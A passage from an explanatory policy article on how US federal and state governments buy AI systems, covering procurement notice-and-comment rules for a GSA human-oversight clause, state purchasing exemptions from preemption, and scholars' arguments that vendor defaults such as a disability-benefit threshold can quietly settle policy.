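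A separate procurement statute requires public notice and comment for some purchasing policies. If a policy significantly affects contractors or has significant effects outside the agency, the agency must generally publish it in the Federal Register 60 days before it takes effect and accept comments for at least 30 days. The agency can waive this in urgent and compelling circumstances, but the policy is then temporary until the agency has considered comments.

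GSA's first attempt would have been hard to defend under this statute, because GSA posted the text for only two weeks, which is too short, and on a contractors' web page instead of in the Federal Register. The June publication easily met both time limits. The remaining question is whether comments on the June draft count as comments on the September text, which differs from it. GSA could argue that the final clause grew out of the draft and mostly reduced contractors' duties, but a critic could respond that nobody had a chance to object to the new wording before contracting officers began to use it.

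The man with the disability benefit would have trouble raising that argument in court. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that procurement law generally lets only disappointed competitors challenge a contracting decision. Contractors can refuse a new clause in theory, but Venable notes that GSA often denies exceptions to its mass modifications and may decline to extend the contract of a firm that has not acted on them.

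### What states may demand as buyers

States have considerable freedom over what they buy, and the federal government has so far said it will respect that freedom for AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with his policy. He told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on several subjects, including state governments' own procurement and use of AI. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework kept an exemption for a state's own use of AI, including its purchases.

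These exemptions offer less protection than they may seem to, because they limit only what the White House proposes, and Congress could pass a law without them. The December order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the procurement exemption does not expressly cover those lawsuits.

If Congress does override state AI laws, older cases suggest which state purchasing rules would still be allowed. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule under which the state would not buy from firms that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The Court saw this as an attempt to regulate those firms, which was a federal matter, rather than ordinary purchasing. In 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement on its own project to clean up Boston Harbor, because the agency was managing work it was paying for.

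By the same reasoning, a state could probably require an approval step in its own benefits software. Its legal position would be weaker if it refused to buy from any vendor that sold software without that step to insurers. As with the federal vaccine mandate, the legal risk rises when the buyer tries to control what a firm does outside the contract.

A state can at least make its rules harder to drop. A Maryland statute requires a governance document for the state's use of AI, according to Friedler and Selbst. The governor can change the document but would need the legislature to remove the requirement to have one.

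### When buying software settles a policy question

Mulligan and Bamberger object to the way governments choose AI systems. They argue that an agency can make policy by buying software, without anyone in government realizing that there was a policy decision to make.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. A man named Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing, partly because it took gender into account. His case reached the state's highest court, but no court established how the program used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had considered the question, and concluded that it had left the decision to the vendor. They also cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction,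 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied the algorithm and details of its development.

A technical setting can decide policy. Suppose a vendor's system reviews 1,000 disability claims and recommends stopping a benefit when it is at least 70% confident that the claimant no longer qualifies. It recommends stopping 200 benefits, 60 of them wrongly. With a 90% threshold, it would recommend stopping 100, 10 of them wrongly. At the lower threshold, the system catches 50 more people who no longer qualify, but it also wrongly recommends cutting off 50 more who do. If the agency accepts the vendor's default, the vendor has decided whether that tradeoff is acceptable, and Congress and the agency may never have discussed it.

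Mulligan and Bamberger want the agency to treat such a choice like any other policy decision, by consulting experts, letting the public see the options and recording its reasons. A court could then reject the choice as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency had not thought about it. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* points out that Mulligan and Bamberger want this procedure only for some purchases. They suggest asking whether a design choice limits what officials can decide later, and whether it involves a choice between values. The threshold for stopping benefits does both, while the design of software for managing office supplies probably does neither.

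They also propose "contestable design", in which software shows its users the values built into it and prompts them to question those values. The disability system could show caseworkers the threshold and require an official to set it. People would then control how the system treats everyone, which caseworkers can't do by approving claims one at a time.

Their proposal for expertise has aged less well. They wanted agencies to draw on central teams such as the US Digital Service and 18F, a technology group at GSA. In early 2025, GSA closed 18F and President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, part of his effort to cut spending.

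### Whether expert rules are enough

Friedler and Selbst offer a partial reply to Mulligan and Bamberger's criticism. They argue that OMB's memoranda have more democratic legitimacy than the AI governance products that companies sell, because the government wrote the memoranda in the public interest and took public comments, and administrations of both parties largely kept them. Without such rules, agencies would more often use the vendor's defaults. OMB's impact assessment at least requires an official to examine a system before accepting its risk.

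This is a good argument for having the memoranda, but it is stronger for some parts than others. The public commented on the draft that led to the 2024 version. The 2025 cuts lack that support if nobody outside government could comment on them. The impact assessment is also an internal document, so a disability claimant can't comment on the threshold before the agency adopts it and may never learn what it is.

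Mulligan and Bamberger do not insist on legislation. Agencies routinely make binding rules under powers Congress has given them, so an expert rule from the executive branch could meet their standard if the agency heard from the public and gave its reasons. GSA came fairly close over the summer, when it published a draft, opened a comment period and held a listening session. But it did not show how it had weighed the comments. According to FedScoop, GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line list of its changes, and a spokesperson explained them only in general terms, such as improving "commercial workability".

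Formal rulemaking would give GSA a chance to explain its reasons more fully, because agencies normally answer the main comments when they publish a final rule. A group representing benefit claimants could ask why GSA no longer requires simply "a means" of human oversight, and GSA would have to defend the phrase "commercially reasonable" in public.
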